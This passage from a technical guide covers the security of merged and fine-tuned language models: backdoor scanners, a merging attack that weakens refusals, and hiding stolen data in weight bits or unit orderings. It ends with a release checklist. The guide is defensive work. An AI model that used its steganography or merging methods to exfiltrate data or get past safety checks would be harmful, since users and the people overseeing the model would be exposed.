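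Checking is harder without the original model. Tanveer's scanner, which can work without it, identified four of five models with backdoors and marked the fifth as suspicious, but it also marked all 17 clean models as suspicious. These methods are worth trying on a fine-tuned model that many people will use, but a clean result does not show that the model is safe.

### When safe models merge into an unsafe one

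A merged model can also behave badly because of its inputs, even if the tool is honest. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered pairs of models so that the changes did limited harm in each model but combined during merging to weaken its refusals. They tested the models on a set of 520 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers:

| Model family | First model, original → altered | Second model, original → altered | Merge of the originals | Merge of the altered models |
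|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1 → 26.3 | 8.1 → 29.0 | 1.9 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3 | 1.0 → 23.3 | 1.9 → 3.1 | 3.1 | 81.0 |
| Mistral | 25.0 → 23.1 | 21.9 → 26.2 | 24.0 | 85.4 |

Li and colleagues describe the altered models as about as safe as the originals. That is fair for the Mistral pair, but both Llama 2 models had become much less safe even before merging. The alterations also made the models less capable. One Mistral model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 64.1 to 48.1 percent. Carefully testing the models before merging would therefore have raised suspicion in several cases, although someone without the original scores might have taken the altered models for mediocre ones.

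The attack needs control of both inputs and works best when the merge weights them similarly. *RogueMerge* (2026) studies an attacker who supplies one malicious model without knowing the merge settings. Both inputs in the example merge come from Qwen, so either attack would require someone to tamper with Qwen's repositories or the downloads. A merge of models from several unknown publishers is much more exposed. Any merged model needs its own safety test, because good results for the inputs don't show that the merged model is safe.

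### Data hidden in the numbers

Weights can carry stolen data out of an isolated run. If a tool hides one bit in each of Qwen3-8B's 8.2 billion parameters, the model can hold about 1.03 GB of hidden data (8.2 billion bits / 8). That is enough for every password and key on a workstation, plus a large private dataset. Once the researcher publishes the model, the attacker can download it and extract the data.

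The model would probably still work well. Changing the last bit of a bfloat16 number alters its value by less than 1 percent. If half of these bits changed, the relative change in each tensor would be about 0.004, which is easy to mistake for part of a fine-tune. Quantising to 8 bits discards far more precision than that, and it barely lowered the scores of Neural Magic's Llama model.

A tool can also hide data in the order of the weights. Reordering the hidden units in a model's layers doesn't change its output, apart from small rounding differences, as long as the connected matrices are reordered to match. A layer with n units has n! possible orders, so the order can encode log₂(n!) bits. In *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, Wood and Stringer (2026) calculated a capacity of 714 KB for both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They stored an image of that size in Mistral 7B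 and recovered it perfectly from a safetensors file. The altered model chose the same next token as the original 98.7 percent of the time. By the same formula, Qwen3-8B could hold about 677 KB.

The tensor comparison would reveal a complete reordering of the rows, because the new and old rows would be nearly unrelated. The relative change would be about √2 (1.4), far more than an ordinary fine-tune produces. Reordering only a few rows would be harder to notice, but is enough to encode a short secret such as an access token.

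Wood and Stringer propose shuffling a model's units at random to destroy malware that arrives inside it. In their tests on a small Llama model, this prevented the recovery of hidden data in every trial, for three earlier hiding methods. Shuffling probably gives less protection against a leak, because someone with the public base model could match its rows to the shuffled ones, restore the order and read data hidden in the last bits. Rounding the weights again would erase those bits, but some hiding methods add error correction or change more than the last bit.

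Digregorio and colleagues note that Hugging Face scans uploads for accidentally published credentials. But a key spread over millions of weights would not look like a credential. The reliable protection is to keep secrets out of the run. A researcher who has fine-tuned on confidential data with an untrusted tool should not publish the weights, even if they pass every check. The example merge read only public files, so its output contains no private data.

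### Testing and release

The tests should run in a second container without network access, whose image contains a test program and none of the editing tool's packages. The container has the same restrictions as the merge, with read-only access to the quarantine folder and a GPU if the tests need one.

1. **Load the model** with `trust_remote_code=False` and `use_safetensors=True`, and ask it a few questions. Nonsense usually means a wrong tokenizer or damaged weights.
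2. **Measure its abilities** on the same questions as both inputs. A large unexplained drop can be a bug or, as in the altered Mistral models, a side effect of tampering.
3. **Test its refusals**, again next to both inputs. Averaging a conversational model with its base version may weaken refusals without any attack. If the model gives no harmful answer to 520 requests, the 3/n rule puts the true rate below about 0.6 percent for requests of that kind. The result does not cover a trigger that the test never used.
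4. **Try the intended use**, with realistic documents and phrasing. The triggers in Fogel and colleagues' study were phrases that users might plausibly type.
5. **Check the hashes** in quarantine.sha256 once more, then upload from a clean container that holds only the quarantine folder and a token for the one repository. Downloading the published files to another folder and repeating the check confirms that nothing changed on the way.

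As Tanveer points out, a matching hash or signature does not show how the model behaves, so the model's page should list the tests and their results next to the hashes.

Even after a careful release, a newly edited model should start without access to credentials, payments or a command line. A backdoor that would only produce a bad answer in a text-only model can cause harmful actions in an agent with access to a browser or a command line. In one of Fogel and colleagues' demonstrations, a shopping agent with an altered template sent the user's card details to the attacker in all four trials and then completed the purchase normally.
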